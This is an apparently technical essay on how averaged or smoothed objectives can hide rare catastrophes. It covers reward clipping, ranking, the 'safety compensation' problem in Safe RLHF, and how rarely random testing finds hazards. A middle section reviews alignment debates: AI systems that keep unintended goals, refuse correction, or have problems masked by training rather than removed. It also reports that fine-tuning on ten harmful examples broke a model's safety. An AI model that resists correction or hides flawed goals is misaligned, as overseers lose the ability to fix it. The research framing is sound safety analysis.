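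In practice the algorithm draws a limited number of answers to each question. At every threshold, it divides one unit of credit equally among the answers whose rewards exceed it. Suppose four answers earn rewards of 0, 0.2, 0.2 and 1. The three answers with nonzero rewards share the credit for thresholds up to 0.2, which gives them 0.067 each. The best answer also receives all 0.8 of the credit for higher thresholds, for a total of 0.867. It counts 13 times as much as an answer with a reward of 0.2, compared with 5 times as much under the plain average.

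With N samples, this emphasis can multiply a rare threshold's ordinary weight by at most N, and an excellent answer that never appears in the samples receives no credit.

Ramasubramanian and colleagues compared TailRL with GRPO and RLOO, two common methods that sample a group of answers and reinforce those with above-average rewards. They used four tasks:

| Task | Reward | Result of GRPO and RLOO | Result of TailRL |
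|---|---|---|---|
| Draw a box around an object in a photograph | Overlap with the correct box | Less accurate, using 1,024 samples per image | More accurate, using as few as 16 |
| Find a shortest path through a 17 × 17 maze | Closeness to the goal, then shortness of the path | Unreliable when the initial model rarely succeeds | Learns from an initial success rate of 0.01% |
| Click on the right part of a computer screen | Closeness to the target, with a bonus for hitting it | RLOO reaches its best result with 1,024 tries | Matches RLOO with 8 tries (smaller model) or 4 (larger model) |
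| Make a C++ program run faster | Speed-up if all tests pass, otherwise 0 | Best of 1,024 samples: 0.98 and 0.96 times the original speed | Best of 1,024 samples: 7.7 times the original speed |

On the mazes, TailRL's advantage depended on how rare success was at the start. With initial success rates near 1%, the expected-reward methods learned well too. On the screen task, TailRL and RLOO hit the target about equally often on the first try, so TailRL's advantage there came from having several tries.

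In the programming task, a rewritten program gets no reward unless it passes every test, while an unchanged copy of the original passes and gets a reward of 1. Before training, 74.4% of the model's answers were incorrect, 23.5% were correct but no faster, and 2.1% were correct and faster. Attempts at a fivefold speedup must succeed more than 20% of the time to get a higher average reward than copying.

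GRPO and RLOO learned to copy, and the variety of their answers collapsed. More than 98% of their programs passed the tests, but their average reward stayed just below 1. TailRL kept producing risky rewrites, so more of its programs failed, but its average reward reached 2.92 and was still rising when training ended.

TailRL found a policy with nearly three times the expected reward of copying, so copying was not the best policy even by the standard that GRPO and RLOO used. GRPO and RLOO stopped at a poor local solution because rewriting initially failed too often to compete with copying. In the smoothing argument, by contrast, even a perfect search would choose the wrong solution.

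The averaging in this experiment also differs from Gaussian smoothing. The model's weights determine how likely each answer is, and training can raise the probability of a rare, precise answer until the model gives it every time. The average reward then equals the reward for that answer, whereas Gaussian smoothing with a fixed σ always lowers an isolated narrow peak. These results show that training on an average reward can abandon rare, valuable behaviour, but they do not measure how much weight noise that behaviour would tolerate.

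### Are good goals a small target?

AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, have long argued about whether those goals are a small target. Yudkowsky (2009) argues in *Value is Fragile* that they are, because human values have many components and leaving out a single one can make the future nearly worthless even if all the others are right.

His main example is boredom. A powerful mind with every human value except a dislike of repetition might spend the rest of time replaying one ideal experience. Another mind might value the feeling of making a discovery or helping a friend, but not care whether the discovery or the friend was real. A third might make real discoveries but have no conscious experience, so nobody would enjoy them. He is less sure that this third kind of mind is possible.

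The argument depends on the mind being a strong optimiser that will not notice or repair the omission. Such a mind judges any proposed repair by its existing goals, which do not include the omitted value. Yudkowsky claims that more than one kind of error is fatal, not that every error is. Geometrically, the target is very thin in some directions and may be broad in others.

Christiano (2017), in *Corrigibility*, argues that developers need not hit the target exactly. He uses "corrigible" for an AI that helps people find and correct its mistakes, keeps them informed and leaves them in control. Even with imperfect knowledge of its overseer's preferences, such a system could know that the overseer would want that knowledge to improve. It would therefore help people correct it and build successors closer to what the overseer wants.

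Christiano calls this a broad basin of attraction, meaning a set of starting points from which a process moves towards the same kind of result. (In the earlier sections, a basin is a region where the objective is nearly constant, and no such process is involved.) He compares a series of corrigible systems to someone walking along the bottom of a ravine, where the slopes correct small missteps, rather than someone on a balance beam.

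The disagreement between Yudkowsky and Christiano resembles the peg problem. Yudkowsky describes an open-loop system whose initial goals determine the outcome, so the goals have to be precise. Christiano proposes a closed loop in which people keep correcting the system, which works only if the system really wants to be corrected. He notes that if an AI accepts correction only because it shares the overseer's long-term values, a slight difference in those values could make the two adversaries.

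In *A broad basin of attraction around human values?*, Wei Dai (2022) objects that the overseer may be mistaken too. People can hold distorted values, refuse to listen to arguments against them or make careless decisions about new technologies. An AI that faithfully follows such an overseer reaches a good outcome only if there is also a broad basin around the overseer's true values. That basin would also help systems that try to learn human values directly, so corrigibility would lose some of its claimed advantage. In the peg example, the overseer corresponds to the sensor, and better control does not remove the sensor's bias.

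Another objection is that the feedback may stop too early. In *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, Gillen compares AI development to building a new kind of cargo ship that can be tested only on a lake but must survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. The builders will soon fix every leak that appears on the lake. Most of the remaining work is to predict how the ocean differs, which requires a theory of waves, materials and wear.

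The AI equivalent of the storm is a system that has done years of research, improved itself and thought hard about its own aims. Gillen expects this to expose unintended goals that earlier tests missed. Developers often fix bad behaviour by training on examples of it, which may hide the evidence of a problem without removing its cause. He agrees that better tests improve the odds somewhat, but he thinks the gains soon level off and considers this route almost certain to fail. He bases this estimate on his own reasoning about possible designs, which he admits could be biased in either direction.

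*Corrigibility Transformation* (2026) addresses an earlier part of the problem, the lack of goals that are both corrigible and competitive. It proposes a method for turning nearly any goal into a version that accepts updates, without losing performance. If the method works as described, developers could specify acceptance of correction separately from the rest of the goal. They would still have to train a system that has the transformed goal, and notice when it needs correcting.

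A further approach is to optimise less. Gillen (2023), in *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, observes that a system searching for the plan with the highest estimated value tends to find plans whose value it has overestimated. He proposes choosing at random from the better plans, and being more selective when the estimate is more reliable. If the system samples from the top 1% of the plans a person might make, no plan becomes more than 100 times as likely as it was among the person's plans. An estimate that is off by 0.0001 on average over the person's plans is therefore off by at most 0.01 on average over the selected ones.

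An approximately correct goal is good enough for a system that limits how hard it optimizes, but such a system also passes up most of the exceptionally good plans. If the estimate is very unreliable, the limit allows very little selection, which would tempt developers to remove it. The guarantee also gives little protection in situations absent from the data used to check the estimate.

These arguments are about the size of a target in a space of goals, which differs from its width under noise in a network's weights. For example, only one of 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible keys is right, but the program that stores a key can store the right one in numbers that tolerate a lot of noise, and it can store a wrong one just as robustly. Similarly, a network might hold a good goal robustly even if good goals are extremely rare, or it might hold a bad one robustly.

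A small change in a network's weights can produce a large change in its goals, and rescaling the weights can alter its tolerance of noise without altering its goals. Christiano concedes that some small changes in the space of possible minds would surely knock an agent off course, so developers have to design agents for which the likely changes are harmless. Forgetting to include boredom is a mistake in specifying a goal, and adding Gaussian noise to every weight is unlikely to reproduce that mistake. A test with weight noise can show how stable a network's existing goal is, but not how likely training was to produce the right one.

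## When a catastrophe occupies a narrow region

A pit lowers the smoothed objective by its depth times the chance that a perturbation lands in it. If the pit lies D below its surroundings, has a flat bottom and catches a fraction p of the perturbations, then

cost of the pit = D · p

A loss of 10,000 that occurs once in a million draws lowers the average outcome by 0.01. An optimiser will make a change that introduces this loss if the change also raises every other outcome by 0.02.

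### How deep a pit the average tolerates

The chance of landing in a pit depends on its volume V and its distance r from the centre of the noise. If the pit is much smaller than σ, then in d dimensions

p ≈ V · exp(−r²/2σ²) / (2πσ²)^(d/2)

Suppose a region contains a pit of depth D, and without the pit it would score G higher than the best alternative. The optimiser still selects that region as long as D · p is less than G. For a round Gaussian pit of width w, the shrinkage formula shows that the pit lowers the smoothed objective at its centre by about D(w/σ)^d. If w is a tenth of σ, the pit must be about ten times as deep as G to change the optimiser's choice in one dimension, and about ten billion times as deep as G in ten dimensions.

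If no outcome can be more than B below the surroundings, a pit with p below G/B cannot change the choice, whatever its shape. Without such a limit, a pit of any size can change the choice if it is deep enough. But even an infinitely deep pit can lower the average only modestly. For example, a reward of −1/√|x| falls without limit as x approaches zero, but its average at x = 0 is −1.72 when σ = 1.

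A reward of −1/|x| is different because the area of the pit is infinite. A Gaussian gives some density to every point on the line, so the smoothed objective is minus infinity everywhere and no point ranks above another. An algorithm that averages a finite sample would still get finite numbers, which would look normal until a draw landed very close to zero.

Many systems impose their own limit by clipping rewards. Agents that learn Atari games often clip every reward to between −1 and 1, because the size of a learning step depends on the size of the rewards. In *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016), typical gradient sizes varied across games by more than six orders of magnitude without clipping and by almost four with it. Rescaling the learning targets instead reduced the variation to less than two orders of magnitude. According to *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement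 Learning* (2019), clipping "radically changes the agent objective". For example, if every nonzero reward exceeds 1, the agent maximises how often it scores and ignores how much. According to *Return-based Scaling* (2021), results with clipping tend to be good on most Atari games, but the agent "becomes blind to large reward events", which makes a few games impossible to solve.

Clipping makes large losses look small in the same way. In the one-dimensional landscape at σ = 1, the pit lowers the average at the hilltop by 0.50 without clipping, but by only 0.13 if the programmer clips rewards at −1. The rank transformation that Salimans and colleagues use also limits how much one terrible outcome can count.

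### A pit at the top of the hill

At σ = 1, the smoothed objective of the running landscape reaches its maximum of 4.87 exactly over the pit. A perfect optimiser of f_σ therefore returns x = −10, where the raw reward is −44.

The raw reward is negative only within about 0.021 of that point. With noise of σ = 1, about 1.6% of draws land there, and their rewards average about −23. The other 98.4% have positive rewards. Keeping the noise in deployment therefore causes an occasional disaster, but deploying the centre without noise causes one every time.

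Moving from x = −10 to x = −9.95 would avoid the pit and give a raw reward of almost 6, while lowering the smoothed value by only about 0.0007. But maximizing the smoothed objective still leads to x = −10, because moving away from the hilltop loses more on the hill than it gains by reducing the chance of landing in the pit.

That balance depends on σ. Near the hilltop, the smoothed hill curves downwards and the smoothed pit curves upwards, and the top stays over the pit as long as the hill's curvature is larger. Ignoring the pit's own tiny width, this requires

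12/(4 + σ²)^(3/2) > 0.5/σ³

which holds for σ above about 0.74. Below that, the single top splits into two that move apart quickly. At σ = 0.7 they are already 0.4 to either side of the pit, where the raw reward is 5.88.

In this landscape, a search that shrinks σ before it finishes escapes the catastrophe. In higher dimensions, σ must shrink much further. If the hill and the pit are round bumps in ten dimensions, with the same heights and widths, the top of the smoothed hill stays over the pit until σ falls to about 0.027, less than three times the pit's width.

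A real optimiser also finds the hilltop only approximately. Individual rewards near the hilltop have a standard deviation of about 4, so detecting a difference of 0.0007 between two points takes tens of millions of independent trials. If the search ends at a random position with a standard deviation of 0.3 around the hilltop, it lands on a negative reward about once in 18 runs. The search therefore usually stops near the pit rather than in it, even though the smoothed objective makes the pit an acceptable place to stop.

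Symmetry can put a pit in the exact centre of a good region. Suppose a robot has to cross a bridge 4 metres wide with a post on its centre line. The robot hits the post if it passes within 10 cm of the centre line, and falls off if it strays more than 2 metres from the line. Each crossing follows a straight path whose sideways position has a Gaussian error with a standard deviation of 1 metre. Aiming at the centre line fails 12.5% of the time, and aiming half a metre to one side fails 14.3% of the time, because the extra falls outnumber the avoided collisions. The robot should therefore aim straight at the post when its steering is noisy. If an engineer then fits perfect steering and leaves the target unchanged, the robot hits the post on every crossing. The Donut landscape of Lehman and colleagues has the same structure with a larger hole.

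### Cliffs and pits

Smoothing protects much better against a broad catastrophic region than against a narrow one. Suppose the reward rises by 1 for each unit moved towards a cliff edge and is −100 everywhere beyond it. The raw objective is highest right at the edge. With σ = 1, the smoothed objective is highest 2.7 units back, where only about 0.3% of perturbations cross the edge. The deployed point gives up 2.7 units of reward and is safe. The depth of the drop has little effect on this margin because the Gaussian tail falls off so fast. If the drop is 10,000, the best point is still only 4.1 units back.

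The next table compares this cliff with the pit in the running landscape, both in its original position and moved one unit to the side of the hilltop. All figures are for σ = 1.

| Hazard | Highest point of the smoothed objective | Reward with the noise off | Draws that end in disaster with the noise on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff | 2.7 units from the edge | 2.7 below the best | 0.3% |
| Pit beside the hilltop | 1.27 units from the pit | 5.95 | 0.8% |
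| Pit at the hilltop | In the pit | −44 | 1.6% |

A pit beside the hilltop pushes the solution only 0.27 units away from it. Smoothing mostly dilutes the pit's effect on the objective. This does no harm if the noise goes away, because the deployed point isn't in the pit.

Cliff walking, a standard exercise in reinforcement learning, shows an agent keeping its distance from a cliff. The agent crosses a grid 12 squares wide from the bottom left corner to the bottom right, and the ten squares between those corners are the cliff. It loses 1 point for each step and 100 points for stepping off the cliff, which also returns it to the start. The shortest route runs along the edge. While learning, the agent takes the move it estimates to be best 90% of the time and a random move otherwise.

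The exercise compares two algorithms that learn Q(s, a), an estimate of the total reward after taking action a in square s. After each move, both nudge the estimate towards the reward just received plus the estimated value of what follows. Q-learning uses the value of the best action in the next square:

r + max Q(s′, a′)

SARSA uses the value of the action that the agent really takes next, including a random one:

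r + Q(s′, a′)

Q-learning values each move as if the agent had stopped exploring, so it learns the path along the cliff's edge. SARSA accounts for the agent's occasional random moves and learns a longer route further up the grid. SARSA scores better during training because Q-learning's agent keeps falling off the cliff.

The expected loss is again depth times probability. One move in 40 is a random step down, so an agent that walks past all ten squares has about a 22% chance of falling and losing 100 points. Moving one row higher adds two steps. If only one square were deadly and the penalty were 50, the expected loss from walking past it would be 1.25 points, plus a fraction of a point for restarting. The detour would then lose more points than it saved on average, so SARSA's agent would have no reason to avoid the edge.

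If the random moves gradually disappear, both algorithms end up taking the route along the edge, which is the right one for an agent that never moves at random. In this exercise, noise can make an agent too careful but can't make it choose the cliff, because the noise changes single moves without hiding what the intended move would do. The hilltop pit is more dangerous because the smoothed objective gives a high score to the disastrous point itself.

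### Steep drops near trained policies

Montenegro and colleagues prove a guarantee for switching off noise in a policy's parameters. If L is the steepest slope of the noiseless return, its value at any point differs from the noisy average by at most

L · √d · σ

They also construct a problem in which optimising the noisy average loses at least 0.28 times this amount, so no guarantee of the same form can be much stronger.

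The pit makes the guarantee useless for the running landscape. Its sides have a slope of about 3,000, so at σ = 1 the guarantee allows removing the noise to change the reward by about 3,000, while the actual change at the hilltop is about 49. Guaranteeing a change of less than 1 would require σ below about 0.0003, roughly a thirtieth of the pit's width. *Structured Evolution with Compact Architectures for Scalable Policy Optimization* (2018), which trains policies on a Gaussian-smoothed objective, notes that one may hope the best smoothed parameters are close to the best raw ones, but "in general no guarantees can be given".

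Small changes to a trained policy's parameters can sharply reduce its reward. *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise* (2023) studied agents trained to imitate an expert, and measured the reward on a grid of policies around two points in a training run. Good and bad policies lay very close together along the directions of the training gradients. The imitation loss, which the training minimised, was much smoother and almost linear over the same region, so the drops in reward were hard to detect from the loss.

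This shows that a small change in the weights can ruin a policy, but not how often isolated pits lie inside good regions. The grid covered only two directions, both taken from gradients, and a drop that looks narrow in such a slice can be the edge of a large bad region.

### The case for the mean

There is a good argument that an optimiser should accept some severe but improbable losses. People reasonably drive to work even though they might die on the way. If the real system will be perturbed with the same σ, and the reward correctly measures how bad each outcome is, f_σ(x) is the expected value of choosing x. An option that averages 4.87 is then better than one that averages 4.79, even if its worst outcome is worse.

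The usual justification is a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) uses to analyse when rewards can express a goal. The theorem concerns preferences between gambles and requires four conditions:

- Completeness: for any two gambles, one is better or they are equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
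- Independence: mixing two gambles with the same third one, in the same proportions, doesn't change which is better.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

Preferences meet all four conditions exactly when some function u exists such that the better gamble always has the higher average u. Continuity matters most for catastrophes. It implies that some chance of the catastrophe is small enough to accept for a gain, so no outcome can be infinitely bad.

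Not everyone accepts the conditions. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a reward function can't express goals that allow incomparable outcomes (neither is better, and they aren't equal) or incommensurable values (which have no common scale). Someone who thinks that no amount of convenience can make up for a death treats the two as incommensurable. They can't score the pit on the same scale as convenience, so the average can't represent their view.

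The theorem shows that some u exists for consistent preferences, but the designer still has to find it and can't use the theorem to check whether the numbers in a given reward function are the right ones.

### Getting the price right

One can choose the depth of a pit, meaning the loss the reward function assigns to a disaster, by asking what risks people would accept. Someone who would refuse a 1% chance of a disaster in return for a sure gain of 0.5 considers the disaster at least 50 points worse than the ordinary outcome. If the reward function assigns it a loss of only 20, the optimiser will take risks that this person would refuse.

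Small errors in the assumed depth of the pit can matter a great deal. In the running landscape at σ = 1, the smoothed objective peaks over the pit for any depth up to about 107. The assumed depth is 50, so if the true depth is a little more than twice that, the optimiser's choice no longer maximises even the true average. If the true depth is 5,000, an optimiser that assumes 50 would still choose x = −10, where the true average would be about −45. The best point lies 3.1 units away and has a smoothed value of 1.64.

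Gaussian noise gives every point some chance of disaster, so an infinite penalty would make every average minus infinity, as happens with −1/|x|, and the averages could no longer be used to compare points. A designer who wants to rule out a catastrophe completely has to use noise that can't reach it, or a rule separate from the average.

### Losses that cannot be undone

The weight an objective gives to a rare catastrophe can be right for a single decision but wrong for a repeated one. Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, describe a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses a point per time step. The direct route takes 10 steps and passes through a crowd, where there is a 1% chance on each trip that somebody destroys the robot. The safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route averages about 89 points per trip and the safe route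 80, but a robot that always takes the direct route will almost surely be destroyed eventually.

They use the example to argue that the expected value can be a poor objective. They call a reward process ergodic if the long-run average of a single run equals the average over many runs. The direct route is not ergodic because destruction ends the run for good.

The expected value gives a better answer here if it covers the whole series. Over n trips, the direct route earns an expected total of 8,910(1 − 0.99ⁿ), compared with 80n for the safe route. The safe route is ahead from the 23rd trip, and over 100 trips it earns 8,000, compared with about 5,650 for the direct route. A robot that can change its route should use the crowded one only for its last 11 trips, when few later deliveries are at risk. The average per trip was misleading because it counted the destroyed robot as one missed delivery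 and left out all the later ones.

The problem in their other example is harder to fix. An agent starts with 100 points and bets on a fair coin. Heads adds 50% to the stake and tails removes 40%. Betting everything raises expected wealth by 5% per round, so the mean after 100 rounds is about 13,000. But a win and a loss together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so the median after 100 rounds is about half a point, and only about 14% of agents end with more than they started with. The mean is high because a few agents win enormous amounts. Baumann and colleagues report that agents trained with PPO, a widely used policy gradient method, also lost wealth, though less than agents that bet everything.

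A defender of expected value can reply that the agent should average the logarithm of its wealth, since doubling a small fortune may matter as much as doubling a large one. The agent then stakes 25%, and its wealth grows slowly. The theorem permits this because it allows any u, but the logarithm is a different reward from the original one. Expected value gave the right answer only after someone had worked out what the rewards were worth over the whole series.

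The same question applies to Gaussian noise. If a factory makes 1,000 parts at x = −10 with σ = 1, about 16 have negative rewards, and the mean describes the batch well. If one machine at the same setting receives a new perturbation every day and any negative reward destroys it, it has an 81% chance of being destroyed within 100 days. The smoothed value is 4.87 in both cases.

### When the real noise is different

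The expected value is also accurate only if the training noise matches the noise in deployment. The table shows the average reward at two points under different amounts of deployment noise. An optimiser trained at σ = 1 would choose x = −10, because that point scores slightly higher in the last row.

| Real noise | Average at x = −10 | Chance of a negative reward at x = −10 | Average at x = −9.5 |
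|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −44.0 | 100% | 5.82 |
| 0.01 | −29.4 | 96% | 5.82 |
| 0.1 | 1.02 | 16% | 5.81 |
| 0.3 | 4.27 | 5.5% | 5.34 |
| 1 | 4.87 | 1.6% | 4.79 |

At x = −10, reducing the noise makes the system perform worse, at least once the noise is below 0.74. An engineer who replaced an imprecise actuator with a precise one would turn an occasional failure into a constant one. Moving half a unit away lowers the expected objective by 0.08 if the noise is as large as expected, but raises it by nearly 50 if there is no noise.

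Adding a safety constraint doesn't help if the constraint is also an average over the training noise. Suppose the constraint allows negative rewards in at most 2% of cases. At σ = 1 the hilltop satisfies it, because the reward is negative in only 1.6% of cases. With the noise switched off, the reward there is negative every time.

In *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Montenegro, Cesani and colleagues (2025) study this kind of training, in which limits on expected costs apply while the policy is noisy and the noise is removed afterwards. They prove that their algorithm can reach the best noiseless policy that meets the limits. The proof assumes, among other things, gradient domination, which roughly means that the slope vanishes only where the objective is close to its best value. The running landscape violates this assumption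 because it is practically flat between the hill and the peak.

### Safe answers that offset unsafe ones

In one real case of language-model training, an average hid bad outcomes. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce answers that people prefer. A variant called Safe RLHF uses one learned score for helpfulness and another, called the cost, for harm. An answer counts as safe if its cost is zero or less. The training maximises helpfulness, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model, subject to the average cost being at or below a threshold.

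This average is taken over prompts and the model's answers to them. No Gaussian noise perturbs the weights, so this isn't smoothing, but the arithmetic of the mean is the same.

*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls the problem "safety compensation". If one answer has a cost of −10 and another a cost of 5, the average is −2.5 and the model passes, although half its answers are unsafe. The paper's method, RePO, replaces each negative cost with zero before averaging. The average is then 2.5, and making the safe answer safer can't reduce it.

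They trained two models with both methods and scored the answers on a test set. Llama3.2-3B received ordinary fine-tuning on instructions first.

| Model | Training | Average cost | Safe answers | Safe answers as judged by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 43.99% | 23.74% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% |
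| Llama3.2-3B | Instructions only | 7.51 | 41.59% | 21.98% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.74% | 45.91% |
| Llama3.2-3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.46% | 68.60% |

After Safe RLHF, the Llama model's average cost was well below zero, yet 23% of its answers were unsafe. RePO reduced this to less than 9%, but it also lowered the average cost a great deal, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of preventing offsets from that of a stronger overall push towards safety. The Alpaca results are more informative because the average costs were close, at −12.50 with Safe RLHF and −13.85 with RePO, while the shares of unsafe answers were 9.4% and 3.9%.

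Another of their experiments tests the explanation more directly. They started from a model whose average cost was already below the threshold even though nearly half its answers were unsafe. Training with the average constraint did not make the model any safer, as one would expect if the constraint was already satisfied. Training with RePO reduced the number of unsafe answers.

The same kind of learned cost model guided the training and produced the main test scores, so a model could have learned to score well without becoming safer. RePO also did better in a separate evaluation by GPT-4, which classed many more answers as unsafe, including 28% of those from the better RePO model. RePO's extra safety came with little loss of helpfulness as measured by the learned helpfulness score, which rose slightly for both models under RePO and fell for both under Safe RLHF.

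*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) enforces safety only in expectation. It argues that a limit on every possible answer would require searching for the worst one and make the optimisation brittle. Its penalty replaces negative values with zero, but only after averaging. If two equally likely answers have costs of −10 and 5 and the threshold is zero, the average is −2.5 and the penalty is zero, so the safe answer still offsets the unsafe one.

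Greater statistical confidence doesn't prevent offsetting either. In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) describe an earlier method, HC-RLHF, which limits the expected cost with high confidence. This reduces the risk that the measured average is wrong, but a correct average can still include unsafe answers. Their own method constrains the whole distribution of costs instead.

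RePO removes negative costs and averages the rest, so it doesn't need to search for a worst case. Removing negative costs stops safe answers from offsetting unsafe ones, but averaging still dilutes rare disasters. An answer with a cost of 5,000 that appears once in a million samples adds only 0.005 to RePO's average. In theory, a large enough penalty would make even that unacceptable, but Peng and colleagues cap the penalty to keep training under control, so a small gain in helpfulness can still outweigh a sufficiently rare disaster.

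## Hazards averaged away and hazards never sampled

The previous section used exact averages. An optimiser that estimates an average from random draws can also fail because none of its draws lands in the pit. It may choose the same bad point in both cases, but an exact mean includes the pit's depth times its probability, so the choice already accounts for that loss. If every draw misses the pit, the estimate includes no loss from it, however deep it is.

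Suppose the pit in the running landscape were a hundred times deeper. At σ = 1, the exact smoothed value at the hilltop would fall from 4.87 to about −45, which is enough to move the optimum elsewhere. Yet 41% of batches of 30 perturbations would still contain no negative reward, and those batches would average about 5.4. Drawing more perturbations would correct this estimate. At the original depth, it would only confirm that the pit lowers the smoothed value by 0.50, and the optimum would stay where it is.

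### The chance of missing a hazard

If each draw hits a hazard with probability p, the chance that n independent draws all miss it is

(1 − p)ⁿ

which is close to exp(−np) when p is small. At the hilltop, p is about 1.6% for a negative reward, so 61% of batches of 30 contain none.

| Hazard probability p | Chance that 30 draws miss it | Chance that 10,000 draws miss it | Draws for a 95% chance of a hit |
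|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6% | 61% | practically 0 | 181 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 97% | 0.005% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.7% | 37% | 30,000 |
| 1 in a million | 99.997% | 99% | 3 million |
| 1 in 100 million | almost 100% | 99.99% | 300 million |

The last column also gives the number of clean trials needed to rule out a hazard of that size with 95% confidence, which is roughly 3/p.

*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a self-driving car company that considers one accident bad enough to cancel the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving. The company would have to test-drive the car for at least 100 million miles to be reasonably confident that it is worth deploying. By the 95% standard in the table, it would need 300 million miles without an accident.

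A sample mean can be right on average and still underestimate the cost of a rare hazard in almost every sample. The one-in-a-million loss of 10,000 from the previous section, for example, has an expected cost of 0.01. If we estimate that cost from 1,000 draws, about 999 of every 1,000 estimates will be zero and one will be 10. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that such estimates can't distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰, because the sample mean is almost always zero for both.

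Training uses many batches, so a hazard that most batches miss can still appear somewhere in the run. A hundred batches of 30 around the hilltop would produce about 49 negative rewards, which would be visible in a log. In two dimensions, with a round hill and pit of the same heights and widths, only one draw in 4,700 is negative, and 3,000 draws would miss the pit 53% of the time. In ten dimensions, about one draw in 3 × 10²⁰ is negative, which is too rare to appear in any log.

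### When training discards the size of a disaster

Many algorithms transform rewards before using them, which can hide how bad a sampled disaster was. Salimans and colleagues use ranking, a common choice. *Bridging Spherical Black-Box Optimizers* (2026) gives a version that replaces the reward with rank j among N draws by j/N − 0.5, where rank 1 is the worst.

*Efficient Natural Evolution Strategies* (2012) transforms the sampled values because extreme ones distort the estimated gradient, which can make the search unstable or end it too early. Its transformation goes further than ordinary ranking by giving every draw in the worse half of the batch a weight of zero. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) compares two opposite perturbations at a time and keeps only the sign of the difference between their rewards.

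The table shows what each transformation does to one disastrous draw in a batch of 30 at the hilltop when the other 29 land on the ordinary hill.

| Treatment | A reward of −44 becomes | A reward of −4,400 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| None | −44 | −4,400 |
| Clipping at −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Ranking | −0.467 | −0.467 |
| Zero weight for the worse half | 0 | 0 |
| Sign of a paired difference | −1 | −1 |
| Subtracting the batch mean, dividing by the standard deviation | −5.37 | −5.39 |

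Dividing draws by their batch's standard deviation does not fully preserve their magnitudes, because an extreme draw inflates that standard deviation. In a batch of 30, no draw can end up more than about 5.4 standard deviations from the mean, however extreme it is.

Clipping reduces the effect of a bad outcome but does not remove it. One draw of −44 lowers the batch average by 1.65 without clipping and by 0.21 with it. Ranking keeps only the order of the rewards, so the lowest draw counts the same whether it is a disaster or only slightly worse than the rest. *Natural Evolution Strategies* (2011) uses ranking so that transforming the rewards without changing their order does not affect the algorithm. Raising the penalty for a disaster from 50 to 5,000 therefore has no effect if the disaster already ranked last.

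A hazard's position also affects how strongly it influences the search, because the gradient formula multiplies each reward by the displacement that produced it. A hazard directly under the centre of the noise hardly pushes the search away, even when a draw hits it. At the hilltop, a perturbation that earns a negative reward has a displacement of less than 0.021, so it adds less than 0.03 to the slope estimated from a batch of 30, even without any transformation. A reward of −44 found one unit away would add about 1.5.

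### Random noise and directed search

In many dimensions, random noise is a poor way to look for hazards near a solution. Take a system with 10,000 parameters and σ = 0.01, where a typical perturbation has a length σ√d of about 1. Suppose everything beyond a flat boundary 0.05 away is catastrophic. A step straight towards the boundary would reach it in a twentieth of that length. But a random perturbation crosses it only if its component in that direction exceeds 0.05, or five standard deviations, which happens about once in 3.5 million draws.

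*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) works out this difference for image classifiers by comparing the shortest change that alters an image's label with the distance needed to alter it in a random direction. If the boundary between labels is flat, the random distance is √d times as long, up to a constant factor. In the example above, it would be roughly 5 instead of 0.05.

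A partly directed search picks m random directions and looks for the most damaging combination of them. The distance to the boundary is then about √(d/m) times the shortest distance. In the example, a search over 100 random directions in 10,000 dimensions finds the hazard about 0.5 away, a tenth of the distance along a single random direction.

Fawzi and colleagues tested this formula on four networks trained on handwritten digits, small photographs or ImageNet, using 1,000 images for each measurement. The searches covered between 1% and 100% of the dimensions, and the measured distances averaged 1.00 to 1.10 times the prediction. The theory requires the boundary to curve very little over these distances, and two-dimensional slices of the real boundaries looked nearly flat except where several labels met. The formula does not apply to a small, isolated ball of bad values, which a random direction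 will almost certainly miss at any distance.

The weights of language models show the same contrast. Chen and colleagues found wide basins when the weights moved in random directions, but immediate collapse in the worst direction. *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (2024) reports that the safety of aligned models survives small random changes to the weights, and calls this surprising because fine-tuning breaks it so easily. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment in which fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on just 10 harmful examples raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.8% to 88.8%.

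Random tests support only modest claims about such models. By the formula for missed hazards, if 44 random directions produce no failure, we can claim with 99% confidence that more than 90% of directions are safe, but we can't rule out a dangerous direction that comes up once in a thousand draws.

Random noise can reveal how close a hazard is if it produces at least a few failures. For a flat boundary, the failure rate determines the distance exactly. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) gives the example of a classifier that makes errors on 1% of noisy images at σ = 0.1. If the boundary is flat, the nearest error is about 0.23 away, although the noise perturbations have a length of about 5.5. For most test images in that study, the relationship between error rate and distance was close to this prediction. If 30,000 draws produce no failures, they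 rule out only a flat boundary closer than about 3.7σ, which is 0.037 in the example with 10,000 parameters.

Increasing σ makes a flat boundary easier to hit. At σ = 0.05, about 16% of perturbations would cross the boundary in the example. But a small pit at distance r is most likely to be hit when σ√d equals r. Larger noise spreads the draws over more space, so fewer of them land in the pit. No single noise level therefore suits both kinds of hazard.

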